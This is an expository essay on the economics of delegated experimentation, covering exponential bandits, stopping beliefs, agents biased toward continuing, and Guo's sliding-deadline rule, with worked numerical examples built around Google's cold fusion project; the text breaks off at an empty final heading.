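# Delegating a risky project to an agent who prefers to keep going

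## A project that may never succeed, and who decides when to stop

Economists call it delegated experimentation when one party pays for a project of unknown quality and another runs it. The project may be a dead end, and nobody can find out without spending time or money on it. The party who runs it usually knows more about its prospects than the party who pays, and often wants to continue longer. This problem can arise between a research funder and a laboratory, or between a firm and its own development team. The theory concerns what rules the payer should set and how much she should leave to the other party's judgment.

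Google took on a project of this kind in 2015. In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, had announced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a palladium rod immersed in heavy water. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and most physicists dropped the subject. Matt Trevithick, a program manager at Google, thought they had dropped it too fast. Greshko (2019), in *Cold fusion remains elusive—but these scientists may revive the quest*, reports that Google had spent $10 million on a new search by May 2019, with funding due to last until the end of that year. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) puts the team at roughly 30 people. The team heated 420 samples of nickel powder in hydrogen and found no clear excess heat. They also looked for tritium, a by-product of fusion, and found no more than usual. Berlinguette,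 Munday and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, conceded that the work had "yet to yield any evidence" of the effect. Team member Yet-Ming Chiang told Greshko that the project was "by no means over".

The terms of the theory fit this case fairly well. The principal (by convention "she") bears the cost and sets the rules, and here is Google. The agent ("he") runs the project and knows more about it, and here is the research team, although Trevithick belonged partly to both sides. Experimentation means spending time or money on a project of unknown quality, which may bring success and also reveals whether success is possible. A success is an observed result that can come only if the project is good, or that comes faster if it is. A repeatable run with excess heat would have been a success. The belief is the current probability that the project is good, and it falls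 while no success arrives.

Neither news report mentions a quarrel between Google and its researchers, but the researchers knew things that a funder would not. Part of the work tested an old claim that fusion starts once palladium holds at least seven deuterium atoms for every eight palladium atoms. The team passed that threshold only twice in several dozen tests, so most of the tests provided little evidence for or against the claim. A funder who counted failed runs would become too pessimistic. The researchers would know better, but they might also want to continue because they like the work.

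The University of British Columbia group found other funders and continued. Its bench-top reactor later raised the rate of deuterium fusion by an average of 15 percent, according to the university's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025). The device still used more energy than it produced, and the group measured neutrons, not the anomalous heat reported in 1989. Whether this result vindicates the decision to continue depends on what one would have agreed in 2015 to count as a success.

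### How the belief falls

The standard model of such a project is the exponential bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player divides her time between a safe arm, which has a known payoff, and a risky arm, which may be good or bad. The risky arm could be a new drug tested against an established one, or an untapped oil field. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) uses the model to study several players who learn from one another's experiments, but only the single-player version matters here.

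If the risky arm is good, successes arrive at random at a rate of λ per week of work, and if it is bad, none ever arrives. A single success therefore raises the belief that the arm is good to 1.

Without a success the belief slides. A good project gets through t weeks of work without a success with probability exp(−λt), and a bad project does so with certainty. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds that the project is good by the ratio of those two probabilities:

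odds after t weeks = starting odds × exp(−λt)

Suppose λ = 0.2, so that a good project succeeds once every five weeks on average, and the initial belief that the project is good is 0.5, which is odds of 1. Each week without a success multiplies the odds by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. After five such weeks the odds are 0.37 and the belief is 0.27. After ten, the odds are 0.14 and the belief is 0.12. The belief never reaches zero, so someone has to decide when the remaining chance is too small to continue.

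The belief changes only while the team is working, so a team on half time needs twice as long to learn the same amount. The rate λ matters just as much, because a period without success is informative only to the extent that a good project would have been likely to succeed in that time. The palladium runs that never reached the threshold correspond to weeks with λ close to zero.

A search for a result that may not exist can produce only good news, so the longer it goes without news, the less likely it is that the result exists. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, contrast this with the case in which a breakdown reveals that a project is bad. In that case, the belief that the project is good rises as long as nothing happens, and experimentation continues until there is a breakdown.

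### Why it pays to continue past break-even

Suppose the principal could earn 1 unit a week by putting her resources elsewhere. A good project would earn her 2 units a week on average. With λ = 0.2, each success is therefore worth 10 units. Her benefit-cost ratio, η, is her net gain from a good project divided by what she gives up by working on it, which here is (2 − 1)/1 = 1.

At a belief of 0.5, the principal expects the project to earn her 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit a week, exactly what she gives up. After one day without success, her belief is below 0.5, and from then on each week's expected earnings are less than what she gives up. If she considered only the current week's earnings, she would stop almost at once.

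She should continue, because a success would give her 10 units and also show her that the project is good. From then on she could earn 2 units a week instead of 1. The value of that extra unit depends on how patient she is. Let r be the rate at which she discounts the future, and set it at 0.02 per week, which is steep enough that a payoff a year away counts for about 35 percent of its face value. One extra unit a week forever is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 today, so the first success is worth 10 + 50 = 60 to her.

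Over a short stretch of work at belief p, the chance of a success is 0.2 × p per week. Continuing is worth the cost as long as 0.2 × p × 60 is at least 1, which means p is at least 1/12. If no success comes, a lone decision-maker can stop right after that stretch, having lost only what it cost. This is why she keeps going well below the break-even belief.

The same reasoning in symbols gives the general rule. Write s for what a party gives up per week and h for the value of a success to that party, so that η = (λh − s)/s. At the point of indifference, the shortfall in current earnings equals the value of what a success would teach:

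s − pλh = λp(λh − s)/r

Dividing by s and solving for p gives the stopping belief, the belief at which that party would abandon the project:

p* = r / (r + (λ + r)η)

In odds form it is shorter:

p*/(1 − p*) = r / ((λ + r)η)

Keller and colleagues derive the rule for any number of cooperating players, and Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, applies the one-player version to a principal and an agent who value successes differently. A higher η or more patience lowers the stopping belief. If the principal's discount rate were 0.01 instead of 0.02, she would continue from a belief of 0.5 for 15.2 weeks instead of 12.0. Doubling the success rate λ to 0.4 while η stays at 1 also lowers the stopping belief, but she stops sooner, after 7.6 weeks, because the belief falls twice as fast.

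Even a principal who stops at the right time may abandon a good project. A good project has a 1 in 11 chance of producing nothing in her 12 weeks, and she then never returns to it. To rule out this error, she would have to keep every bad project going forever.

### Two parties, two stopping times

Now an agent runs the project, with the same λ and r but a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5. His ratio is higher than hers because a success is worth more to him relative to what he gives up. For example, it might advance his career. Both see all the same evidence and, for now, start with the same belief of 0.5.

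| | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit-cost ratio η | 1 | 1.5 |
| Break-even belief, 1/(1 + η) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Stopping odds, r/((λ + r)η) | 0.02/0.22 = 1/11 | 0.02/0.33 = 2/33 |
| Stopping belief p* | 1/12, about 0.083 | 2/35, about 0.057 |
| Weeks without success before stopping | 12.0 | 14.0 |

The last row comes from the updating rule. The starting odds are 1, so the principal stops when exp(−0.2t) falls to 1/11, which gives t = ln(11)/0.2 = 2.398/0.2, or about 12.0 weeks. The agent stops when exp(−0.2t) falls to 2/33, which gives t = ln(16.5)/0.2 = 2.803/0.2, or about 14.0 weeks.

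The gap between their stopping times is ln(1.5)/0.2, or about two weeks, whatever the starting belief, provided both would begin the project at all. At week 12 they agree that the next two weeks have a 1 in 36 chance of bringing a success, but he would continue and she would stop. If he gets his way, her expected loss, calculated at week 12, is about a third of one week's outside earnings. A moderate bias causes only a small loss in this example because the belief has just fallen below her stopping point. A larger bias increases the loss more than proportionally, because each additional week is a worse bet than the one before.

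In this model successes keep paying, and a good project is worth running forever. Other models, such as the one in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016), end the project at the first success. An earlier presentation by Halac and colleagues gives the example of Netflix hiring a firm to improve its film recommendations by 10 percent. Once the firm hits the target, the work is finished, so learning that the project was good has no further use. The efficient rule is then to work as long as the belief times the success rate, times the value of a success, covers the cost of the effort. *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026) also lets a single breakthrough end the work. The belief falls along the same curve in all these models. The stopping rules differ partly because the models count the value of a success differently. If a single success paid the principal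 the full 60 units and ended the project, she would again stop at 1/12.

So far the agent has known only what the principal knows. Suppose now that he has studied the project and privately puts its chance of success at either 0.3 or 0.7, while she can say only 0.5. If she knew his estimate, she would want to stop after 7.8 weeks in the first case and 16.2 in the second. If she ordered him to work for 12 weeks whatever his estimate, the weak project would run more than four weeks too long and the strong one would end more than four weeks too early. She has good reason to want his opinion, because his information moves her ideal stopping time by about eight and a half weeks, while his bias makes him want to stop only two weeks later than she would.

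The principal cannot simply ask the agent for his belief and act on the answer, because an agent who believes 0.3 would like 9.8 weeks and can get them by reporting 0.39. Guo makes the general point that agents with weaker projects gain by pretending to have stronger ones. The principal could ignore the agent's report, but then she loses his information. She could also let him run the project as he likes, but then it runs for longer than she wants. How should she use his information without giving him the extra weeks?

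## What counts as a bias toward continuing

An agent who wants more time than the principal planned may be biased, but he may also be better informed, or afraid to announce a failure. The principal would want to respond differently in each case, so "bias" needs a narrow definition.

An agent has a bias toward continuing if his stopping belief, the probability that the project is good at which he would quit, is lower than the principal's. If both start with the same probability and it falls step by step, a biased agent quits after the principal does. In the running example, the principal quits at 8.3 percent and the agent at 5.7 percent, so he is biased. If they quit at the same probability, he is not biased, however many weeks he asks for. Bias in this sense does not imply bad reasoning, because 5.7 percent may be exactly right given his own gains and costs. In the model Guo uses, both would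 keep a good project and drop a bad one if they knew which it was.

### How many extra weeks he wants

Write O for the starting odds. A party stops when O × exp(−λt) falls to r/((λ + r)η), and solving for t gives the stopping time:

t = (1/λ) × [ln O + ln((λ + r)/r) + ln η]

If the two parties share the starting odds, λ and r, only the last term differs between them. Subtracting her time from his leaves

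extra time = (1/λ) × ln(η agent / η principal)

The starting odds have dropped out, so the two-week gap in the running example does not depend on them. If the agent's ratio were 3 instead of 1.5, he would want 5.5 extra weeks. Those would cost her about 1.8 weeks of outside earnings, valued at the moment she would have stopped, which is nearly six times the loss from the two-week gap.

The formula applies only when the starting belief is above both stopping beliefs and the principal and agent are equally patient. At a starting belief of 7 percent, the principal would never begin, while the agent would work for 1.1 weeks. An agent with the principal's ratio of 1 but half her discount rate would want to continue for 3.2 weeks longer than she would. He is biased under the definition, but the formula does not capture his bias.

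The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain why with a simple model in which time only runs forward. When an agent who likes to continue says "stop", the principal learns that she would have preferred to stop earlier, but since that date has passed, the best she can do is stop now. An agent who likes to quit early is harder to believe. When he says "stop", the principal learns that her own ideal date is still ahead, so she is tempted to overrule him, and he will therefore be less frank.

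### Other reasons to continue

An optimistic agent may have a ratio of 1, like the principal's, but start from a belief of 0.7 while she starts from 0.5. He wants to run the project for 16.2 weeks, and she wants to run it for 12.0. He is not biased, but he causes twice as much delay as the biased agent. The two agents would act differently if they held the same belief. If a laboratory that everyone trusts put the chance of a good project at 7 percent, the optimist would stop, because that is below his stopping belief of 8.3 percent, but the biased agent would continue.

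The optimist stays more optimistic than the principal even if they watch the same failed runs, because each week without success multiplies both parties' odds by the same factor, leaving his at 7/3 of hers. To reach the same belief, they have to share the evidence behind their starting beliefs. If he has none to share, she may have to let him fail for a while, and in this example he comes round after 4.2 more weeks. *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (2016) describes a principal who sometimes lets the agent carry out a policy that she is sure is wrong, so that its failure will persuade him.

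An agent may also want to continue because someone else is paying. If a success is worth as much to him as to the principal but he bears only part of the weekly cost, his stopping belief is lower than hers. The definition counts this as a bias, but it comes from the cost-sharing arrangement, which the principal can change.

| Share of the cost he bears | His ratio η | His stopping belief | Extra weeks he wants |
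|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 0.057 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.029 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 19 | 0.005 | 14.7 |

If he bears none of the cost, he never stops.

A ratio of 1.5 can also come from an agent who bears the full cost but values each success at 12.5 units instead of 10. Guo allows for both kinds of difference. The principal's resources may be expensive, or the project may be a modest part of her responsibilities. The principal can find out which applies by making the agent bear the full cost. An agent who previously bore only part of it will then stop when she does. An agent who values success more was already bearing the full cost and still wants his two weeks, so she has to limit his time instead. Shifting costs to the agent can also go too far. In the model of Halac and colleagues, the agent bears the cost of effort and the principal gets the success, so she has to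 pay him to work at all.

A bias toward continuing is different from a reluctance to waste money already spent. In the model of Keller and colleagues, a player's current belief includes everything they need to know about the past, so the stopping rule does not depend on past spending. Imagine two projects that both stand at 7 percent and will both cost 1 unit a week from now on. The first has used up 12 units. The second has used up 100, because the team bought a machine that nobody else wants. The biased agent continues both. An agent who shares the principal's preferences but cannot bear to waste the machine stops the first project and continues the second.

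The comparison works only if the future costs are equal. If past spending bought a machine that makes each further week cheaper, the agent has a good reason to go on longer. If the agent wants to continue because of the past spending itself, as people often do, the principal can give the decision to someone who had no part in that spending.

An agent who fears being judged a failure can keep going even when he privately no longer expects the project to succeed. *Experimenting with Career Concerns* (Halac and Kremer, 2020) studies a manager who learns about a project in private and may delay quitting because admitting failure would hurt his reputation. One of its examples is a banker who rolls over a bad loan. *Reputation Concerns in Risky Experimentation* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2020) finds that less able agents may continue at a loss in the hope of being mistaken for able ones.

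If a budget cut closed every project, the agent who feared for his reputation would be relieved, because nobody could blame him for the closure, while the biased agent would be sorry to lose the remaining chance of success. If the problem is reputation, the principal should make stopping reveal less about the agent, for example by ending all projects of a certain kind on the same date. More data about the project would not help much, since the agent already knows that it is failing.

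Finally, some agents want to continue because they enjoy the salary, staff and laboratory that the funding provides. An agent who can divert the money has a further reason to continue. Such an agent will willingly move to another project with the same pay and staff, whereas an agent who wants this project to succeed will object. If the agent accepts the move, the principal can solve the problem by promising him the next post before she asks whether the current project should end.

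### Wanting success and wanting the project to last

An agent who loves funding is very different from Guo's agent, who wants successes more than the principal does. Guo's agent would stop if the project were proven bad, and he would welcome a success even if it ended the work. An agent who wants the project to last does not care about such proof, and he loses from a success that ends the funding. Suppose each funded week is worth 1 unit to him and ten weeks remain. With the discount rate of 0.02, he would lose about 9 units if a success closed the project today, so he would rather find it later or keep quiet about it.

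Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, model an agent who gets one unit of payoff for every period in which the principal funds him, whatever he produces, so he cares only about how long the funding lasts. The principal does not know whether he is good or bad, and she decides each period whether to fund him, without committing to future funding. A good agent sometimes has a good idea, which always succeeds, and sometimes a risky one, which succeeds occasionally but loses her money on average. A bad agent has only bad ideas, which always fail. The agent spends nothing to try out an idea. One of their examples is a pharmaceutical scientist who recommends an expensive drug trial with little chance of success because he wants to look innovative.

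In this model, funding can continue after a success. Success proves that the agent is good, so it is his best way to stay employed. If the principal already knew that the agent was good, the agent would have nothing to prove and could avoid the risky ideas.

A numerical example shows how much a little doubt can matter. Suppose a good agent has a good idea in 20 percent of periods and a risky one in 40 percent, and a quarter of the risky ones succeed. Funding costs the principal 0.1 per period, a success brings her 1, a failure costs her 2, and she values the next period at 90 percent of this one. If she knows the agent is good and the agent tries only good ideas, she earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period, so the whole relationship is worth 1 to her.

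Now suppose she gives an agent one period to prove himself, and he tries the risky ideas too. Even if he is certainly good, he succeeds with probability 0.3 and fails with probability 0.3. A success is worth 1 now plus 0.9 for the relationship that follows. Her expected payoff is

0.3 × 1.9 − 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = −0.13

so the trial is not worth funding. Deb and colleagues prove that in such a case she never funds him at all, however small her doubt. If she is 99.9 percent sure that he is good, the value of the relationship is still 0 instead of 1.

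In the proof, a principal who keeps paying without seeing a success must eventually reach a last chance, a period after which she will stop unless a success arrives. In that period a good agent tries any risky idea he has, since a failure leaves him no worse off than doing nothing. Bad agents must gamble some of the time too. If they never did, trying something would prove that an agent was good and earn him more funding, so every bad agent would try. The principal foresees this and refuses to fund the last chance. The period before it then becomes the last chance, and the same reasoning applies. A patient principal might accept losses while she learns slowly, but Deb and colleagues show that successes would eventually become too rare to cover her costs.

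The breakdown happens only if failures cost her enough. If a failure cost her 1 instead of 2, she could tolerate the gambling, and she would fund a trial period for any agent she thought more than 37 percent likely to be good. Bonuses do not prevent the breakdown. A bonus for success makes gambling more attractive, and she has no reason to honor a promised payment for failure once she has stopped working with him. Making the agent repay the cost of failures does prevent the breakdown, if he can afford to.

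The result also depends on the assumption that the principal must give an agent who has proved himself at least some chance of further funding. Without that assumption, a fixed term can work. The principal funds the agent for a set number of periods and then stops, whatever he has achieved, so he gains nothing by gambling. In the example, a principal who is 90 percent sure of him would fund up to ten periods. The drawback is that she must let go of an agent who has just shown that he is good. In *Our distrust is very expensive*, an earlier version of the work, Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2019) called this feature unrealistic. By 2022 they were using the same feature to explain why term limits might improve politicians' choices. The danger of breakdown therefore seems greatest for a funder who renews support a month at a time and cannot commit to anything longer.

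### Two hard cases

An agent who overruns the plan may be right to do so. Suppose the agent with a ratio of 1.5 also has good private grounds for a belief of 0.7, while the principal starts from 0.5. She plans to stop after 12.0 weeks, and he wants 18.3. If she knew what he knows, she would approve of the first 4.2 extra weeks, and only the last 2.0 come from bias. An outside observer can't tell these weeks apart, so counting how long agents persist after the principal would have stopped measures information and bias together, and the agent with the longest overrun may be the least biased.

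The other case is an agent who continues because nobody offered him the choice of stopping. A technician told to repeat a test until Friday will do so, and an AI agent told to keep improving a result may do the same. This behavior doesn't show a low stopping belief, since the agent may have concluded days ago that the project should end. Before calling him biased, the principal should tell him that he may stop and will lose nothing by stopping. If he then stops when she would have, she only needs to change the instructions.

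## The optimal rule without payments: a deadline that moves with successes

A principal who can bind herself to a rule but cannot pay the agent usually does best with a deadline. The agent may stop at any time before the deadline and must stop when it arrives. Each success extends the deadline. Guo derives this result for a principal and an agent like those in the running example, except that the agent knows something about the project that the principal does not.

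The agent privately knows his prior, θ, the probability he gives the project of being good before any work begins. The principal knows only how common each prior is among the agents she might be dealing with. Once work begins, both see how much work the agent does and every success he has. The principal announces a rule at the start and keeps to it. She can restrict what the agent does with her resources, but she cannot pay him.

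In the running example, suppose that all priors between 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely. As before, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.02 per week, and the benefit-cost ratios are 1 for the principal and 1.5 for the agent.

### Two numbers describe any policy

The principal could write a very complicated rule, such as one that has the agent work for ten weeks, pause for three, drop to half speed after the first success and quit after the second. Guo shows that the parties care about only two numbers in such a policy. These are w1, the expected amount of work if the project is good, and w0, the expected amount if it is bad. In both, later work is discounted at rate r, and full-time work forever counts as 1.

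Two numbers are enough because only work affects anyone's payoff. A week of work on a good project brings a party an expected net gain of λh − s, and a week on a bad one costs s. The details of the policy matter only through how much work they lead to in each case and how soon, and w1 and w0 already include that. For a party with prior θ and benefit-cost ratio η,

average weekly gain over never starting = s × [θηw1 − (1 − θ)w0]

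Under the policy "work for 12 weeks, and go on only if there has been a success", a bad project always ends at week 12, so w0 = 1 − exp(−0.02 × 12), or about 0.21. A good project has a 10 in 11 chance of succeeding by then and running forever, so w1 is about 0.93.

Suppose the principal tosses a coin and runs the 12-week trial only if it lands heads. Alternatively, suppose she runs the trial for certain but starts it 34.7 weeks late, when discounting has halved its value. Both variants halve w1 and w0, to about 0.46 and 0.11, so neither party prefers one to the other.

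If only good projects succeed, a plain stopping time gets as much work as possible into good projects for any given amount of work on bad ones. In the example, the stopping times trace the curve

w1 = 1 − (1 − w0)^11

where 11 is (λ + r)/r. A later stopping time moves the policy along the curve and raises both numbers. Going from 12 weeks to 14 adds 0.025 to w1 and 0.031 to w0. At a prior of 0.5, the principal gives the two numbers equal weight, so the extra weeks are a loss to her. The agent multiplies the first by 1.5, so they are a gain to him.

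The formula also shows why pessimistic agents would claim to be optimistic. Dividing the bracket by 1 − θ leaves (odds × η)w1 − w0, so only the product of the prior odds and the ratio η affects how a party ranks policies. An agent with a ratio of 1.5 and a prior of 0.5 ranks all policies as the principal would if her prior were 0.6. If she promised to follow her ideal policy for whatever prior he reported, he would report 0.6.

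The principal cannot prevent this exaggeration by changing how she asks for the report, because under any procedure the agent will make the report that leads to the policy he likes best. She may as well let him choose from a list of permitted policies. Her only decision is then what to put on the list.

### Where the cutoff falls

Guo's cutoff rule lets the agent choose any stopping time up to a limit. Agents with a prior below a threshold θ* never reach the limit, so they stop when they like. Agents above θ* would like to continue longer, but they must stop when an agent at θ* would choose to.

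Extending the deadline by one day affects only the agents who would still be working when it arrives, since the others will have quit by then. So the principal should set the deadline at the point where those agents' projects, on average, no longer justify another day.

In terms of priors, θ* is the point where the agent's own choice is the same as the principal's choice would be if she knew only that his prior was at least θ*. Her payoff is linear in the prior, so all she needs is m, the average prior among agents at or above θ*. The two choices coincide when

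η agent × θ*/(1 − θ*) = η principal × m/(1 − m)

With priors spread evenly up to 0.8, m is (θ* + 0.8)/2. Substituting this and multiplying out gives

1.5 × θ*(1.2 − θ*) = (θ* + 0.8)(1 − θ*)

which simplifies to θ*² − 3.2θ* + 1.6 = 0. The solution between 0.2 and 0.8 is θ* = 0.62, or odds of 1.633. The agent stops when the odds reach 2/33, so the deadline is 5 × ln(16.5 × 1.633), or about 16.5 weeks. The average prior above θ* is 0.71, and a principal with that prior would also choose 16.5 weeks.

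| Agent's prior | Principal would choose | Agent would choose | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.1 weeks | 7.1 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| 0.30 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 0.50 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.62 | 14.4 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.71 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.80 | 18.9 | 20.9 | 16.5 |

The deadline never constrains the roughly 70 percent of agents with priors below 0.62, who all run the project two weeks longer than the principal would like. Another 15 percent, with priors between 0.62 and 0.71, have to stop at the deadline but still run longer than she would like. The remaining 15 percent stop too soon, by almost two and a half weeks at a prior of 0.8. As Guo puts it, pessimistic types over-experiment and the most optimistic ones under-experiment.

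So the deadline cuts short the most promising projects and leaves the weak ones alone. To make an agent with a prior of 0.3 stop at 7.8 weeks instead of 9.8, the principal would have to take 9.8 weeks off the list for everybody, and that agent might then choose something longer. Only at the top of the range can she cut the overrun without leaving the agent a later date to choose.

A stronger bias lowers the threshold. If the agent's ratio is 3, the same steps give θ*² − 1.7θ* + 0.4 = 0, so θ* is about 0.28 and the deadline is about 12.8 weeks. Over-experimentation then turns into under-experimentation at a prior of 0.54. At a ratio of 4, θ* reaches 0.2, the bottom of the range, so no agent has any real choice. The deadline is then 12.0 weeks, the same one the principal would set without consulting the agent.

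The deadline also depends on how good the best projects could be. If the priors ran only from 0.2 to 0.6, an agent with a ratio of 1.5 would face a threshold of 0.4 and a deadline of 12.0 weeks instead of 16.5.

### What the freedom and the deadline are each worth

We can use the formula for the principal's payoff to compare the cutoff rule with simpler arrangements. The table shows her expected gain from the whole project, in weeks of outside earnings, averaged over the agent's possible priors.

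| Arrangement | Agent's ratio 1.5 | Agent's ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|
| She knows his prior and decides herself | 18.40 | 18.40 |
| Cutoff rule | 18.27 | 17.92 |
| Agent decides, no deadline | 18.26 | 17.58 |
| She orders 12.0 weeks for everyone | 17.88 | 17.88 |

With the mildly biased agent, nearly all the benefit comes from letting him decide. Adding the 16.5-week deadline is worth only about a hundredth of a week's earnings to the principal, because the agent rarely reaches it without a success and would overrun only slightly if he did.

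When the agent is strongly biased, most of the cutoff rule's value comes from the deadline. Full freedom is worse than the plain order, which ignores his information, and the limited freedom under the cutoff rule adds only 0.04 to the plain order's value. In this example, full freedom beats the plain order up to a ratio of about 2.3.

All these differences are small compared with the total of about 18, which comes mainly from good projects that succeed early and then run forever under every arrangement. They would be a larger share of the total if a success ended the project, or if each week of work cost more relative to what a success brings.

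### When a single cutoff is the best list

A list with a single upper limit is not always best. Guo's sufficient condition concerns how the priors are distributed. Write f(θ) for their density, meaning how common agents with a prior near θ are, and f′(θ) for its slope. The cutoff rule is optimal if, for every θ up to θ*,

η agent/(η agent − η principal) ≥ (3θ − 1) − θ(1 − θ) × f′(θ)/f(θ)

In words, the density must not fall too steeply as the prior rises, and the stronger the agent's bias, the less steeply it may fall.

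The reason is that a principal might gain from a gap in the list. Suppose she permits stopping at week 9 or earlier and at week 11 or later, but not between them. Agents who wanted to stop in the gap must now choose week 9 or week 11. Those who wanted a date closer to week 9 will stop then, which she likes, and the rest will continue to week 11, which she doesn't. If the two groups are about equally large, the gap hurts her on balance, because the harm from an overrun grows more than proportionally with its length. But if far more agents wanted dates near week 9 than near week 11, she can gain from the gap.

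When all priors are equally likely, the slope is zero. With a ratio of 1.5, the left side is 3 and the right side is at most 0.86, so the condition holds. It still holds at a prior of 0.5 if the density there falls by up to 10 percent for each percentage-point increase in the prior. If the density never falls and the agent's ratio is at most twice the principal's, the condition always holds, since 3θ − 1 cannot exceed 2.

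A distribution might fail the test if most agents had the same routine kind of project, with a prior of 0.3, and only a few had a slightly better one. The cutoff rule could still be optimal in that case, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. When the condition holds, the cutoff rule is at least as good for the principal as any other rule without payments, including rules that use a random draw or slow the work down after a success.

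### How the deadline slides

The deadline can also be stated as a belief. In Guo's rule, the principal tracks a calibrated belief, which is what an agent with a prior of exactly θ*, here 0.62, would believe. It starts there and falls by Bayes' rule with each week of work that brings no success. The agent must stop when it reaches 0.057, the belief at which he would choose to stop on his own. His actual belief may differ, but the principal can calculate the calibrated belief from public results alone.

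The deadline is measured in weeks of work, not calendar weeks, because the belief falls only while the agent works. With a calendar deadline, an agent whose equipment arrived late would have to stop before learning as much as the principal intended.

If only good projects can succeed, one success settles the matter. The calibrated belief jumps to 1, and the agent can continue for as long as he likes. The deadline slides in a more interesting way if bad projects sometimes succeed too, at a rate λ0 that is lower than the rate λ1 of a good project. A success is then encouraging but proves nothing. It multiplies the odds that the project is good by λ1/λ0, while t weeks of work multiply them by exp(−(λ1 − λ0)t). The extra time that exactly uses up one success is therefore

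ln(λ1/λ0)/(λ1 − λ0)

Suppose a good project succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per week and a bad one at 0.05. Each success then adds ln(4)/0.15, or about 9.2 weeks, to the deadline. If the original deadline was week 16, a success in week 5 moves it to week 25.2, and another in week 20 moves it to week 34.5. The second success would have added the same amount in week 6 or week 25, so only the number of successes matters, as long as each comes before the current deadline. If bad projects succeeded at a rate of 0.1, each success would be weaker evidence and would add only 6.9 weeks.

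The extra time is always longer than the average wait for a success on a good project (5 weeks here) and shorter than the average wait on a bad one (20 weeks). A good project therefore gains, on average, about 1.8 weeks for each week it uses, while a bad one gains less than half a week. A bad project is certain to run out of time eventually. A good one may run out early through bad luck, but it may also never reach the deadline.

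Under the same condition, Guo proves that the cutoff rule remains optimal for a much wider class of random processes, called Lévy processes. This class covers projects whose results arrive as a continuous noisy measurement instead of separate successes.

Guo mentions Google Wave, a heavily promoted online collaboration tool, as an application. Google canceled it in August 2010 after it missed a goal that executives had set. This fits the rule's requirement that continuation depend on demonstrated success. The rule also requires that the team have full discretion until then, which the cancellation doesn't establish.

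### Why the principal keeps to the rule

When the condition on priors holds, the cutoff rule is time-consistent, meaning that the principal still wants to follow it at every later date. She would not gain by stopping the agent early or by letting him continue past the deadline. This matters because a rule she would later want to break is of little use unless something forces her to keep it.

In week 12 of the running example, with no success so far, the principal is happy to let the agent continue because he has not quit. By then, every agent with a prior below 40 percent has quit, and those who remain have an average prior of 60 percent. After 12 weeks without success, her belief is therefore 12 percent. If she considered only the lack of success, her belief would have fallen from 50 to 8.3 percent, and she would want to stop.

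At week 16.5, the remaining agents have an average prior of 0.71, and her belief is exactly 8.3 percent. If she let the agent go on, the weaker projects would keep dropping out, but not fast enough to offset the continuing lack of success. By week 18, her belief about an agent still working would have fallen to 7.4 percent, so she has no reason to extend the deadline.

An agent who quits before the deadline does not tempt her to intervene either, because her own ideal date has already passed.

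Hörner and Skrzypacz reach a deadline of the same kind in their simple model, where time only runs forward. Suppose the principal's ideal date for acting is equally likely to be any of the next 100 days. The agent knows this date but wants to act 10 days later. The principal can let him choose when to act until day 90. If he has not chosen by then, her ideal date lies between day 80 and day 100, with an average of day 90, so she acts at once.

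She doesn't need to commit to behaving this way, but she does need to believe that the agent's silence is informative. The model also has an equilibrium in which she expects his advice to be uninformative and ignores it, so he has no reason to give honest advice. Announcing the rule in advance is still useful because it lets both of them know which equilibrium they are in.

### When the agent wants to stop too early

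Time consistency depends on the direction of the bias. Suppose the agent's ratio is 2/3 instead of 1.5, perhaps because the work is tedious and a success would mostly benefit the principal. With a prior of 0.5, he would stop at about week 10. If the principal lets agents choose their own dates, she can infer from when he stops that his prior was 0.5. Her belief is then 12 percent, and she would like him to continue for two more weeks.

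She can still order those weeks, so agents will hide their priors unless she commits to a rule in advance. She could promise not to use the information, set a minimum term for agents with weak projects, and let those with strong ones stop when they choose. But she will want to break that promise as soon as an agent relies on it. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that Guo also finds the optimal rule is not time-consistent in this case.

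In *Dynamic Delegation*, Liu and Zhong give one reason why agents might want too little experimentation. A long-lived principal hires a new agent each period. What an agent learns is useful to her for years, but he leaves before he can benefit from it, so she has more reason to experiment than he does. A research director who relies on people with one-year contracts might find a minimum term for projects more helpful than a deadline, but she would have to make it hard for herself to waive.

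### What payments would change

So far the principal has been unable to pay the agent. Guo also considers payments that can go only from the principal to the agent, so the principal can reward him for stopping but can't fine him for going on.

A reward for stopping earlier can be cheap, because an agent near his ideal stopping date loses little from a small change. Suppose an agent with a prior of 0.2 would stop at 7.1 weeks, and that he bears the full weekly cost but values successes more than the principal does. Stopping one week earlier would cost him about 0.08 of a week's earnings and bring her 0.18, so a payment of 0.1 would leave both better off.

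Paying an agent to stop a week earlier costs much more when the agent's project is stronger. If the principal paid an agent with a prior of 0.5 to stop at week 13 instead of week 14, agents with weaker projects could wait until week 13 and collect the same payment. To keep them from waiting, she would have to pay them for stopping sooner, although she would gain nothing new in return. The more agents with weaker projects there are, the more this costs her. Payments are therefore most useful for getting the weakest projects to end sooner, which a deadline alone does not do.

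If the agent could also pay the principal, she could charge him 0.25 units for each week of work. His cost would rise from 1 to 1.25 while a good project still brought him 2.5 a week, so his ratio would fall to 1, the same as hers. He would then stop at 8.3 percent whatever his prior, and she would not need to learn it. But few research teams could pay such a fee themselves, and the income might tempt her to keep weak projects open.

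### How far the assumptions can bend

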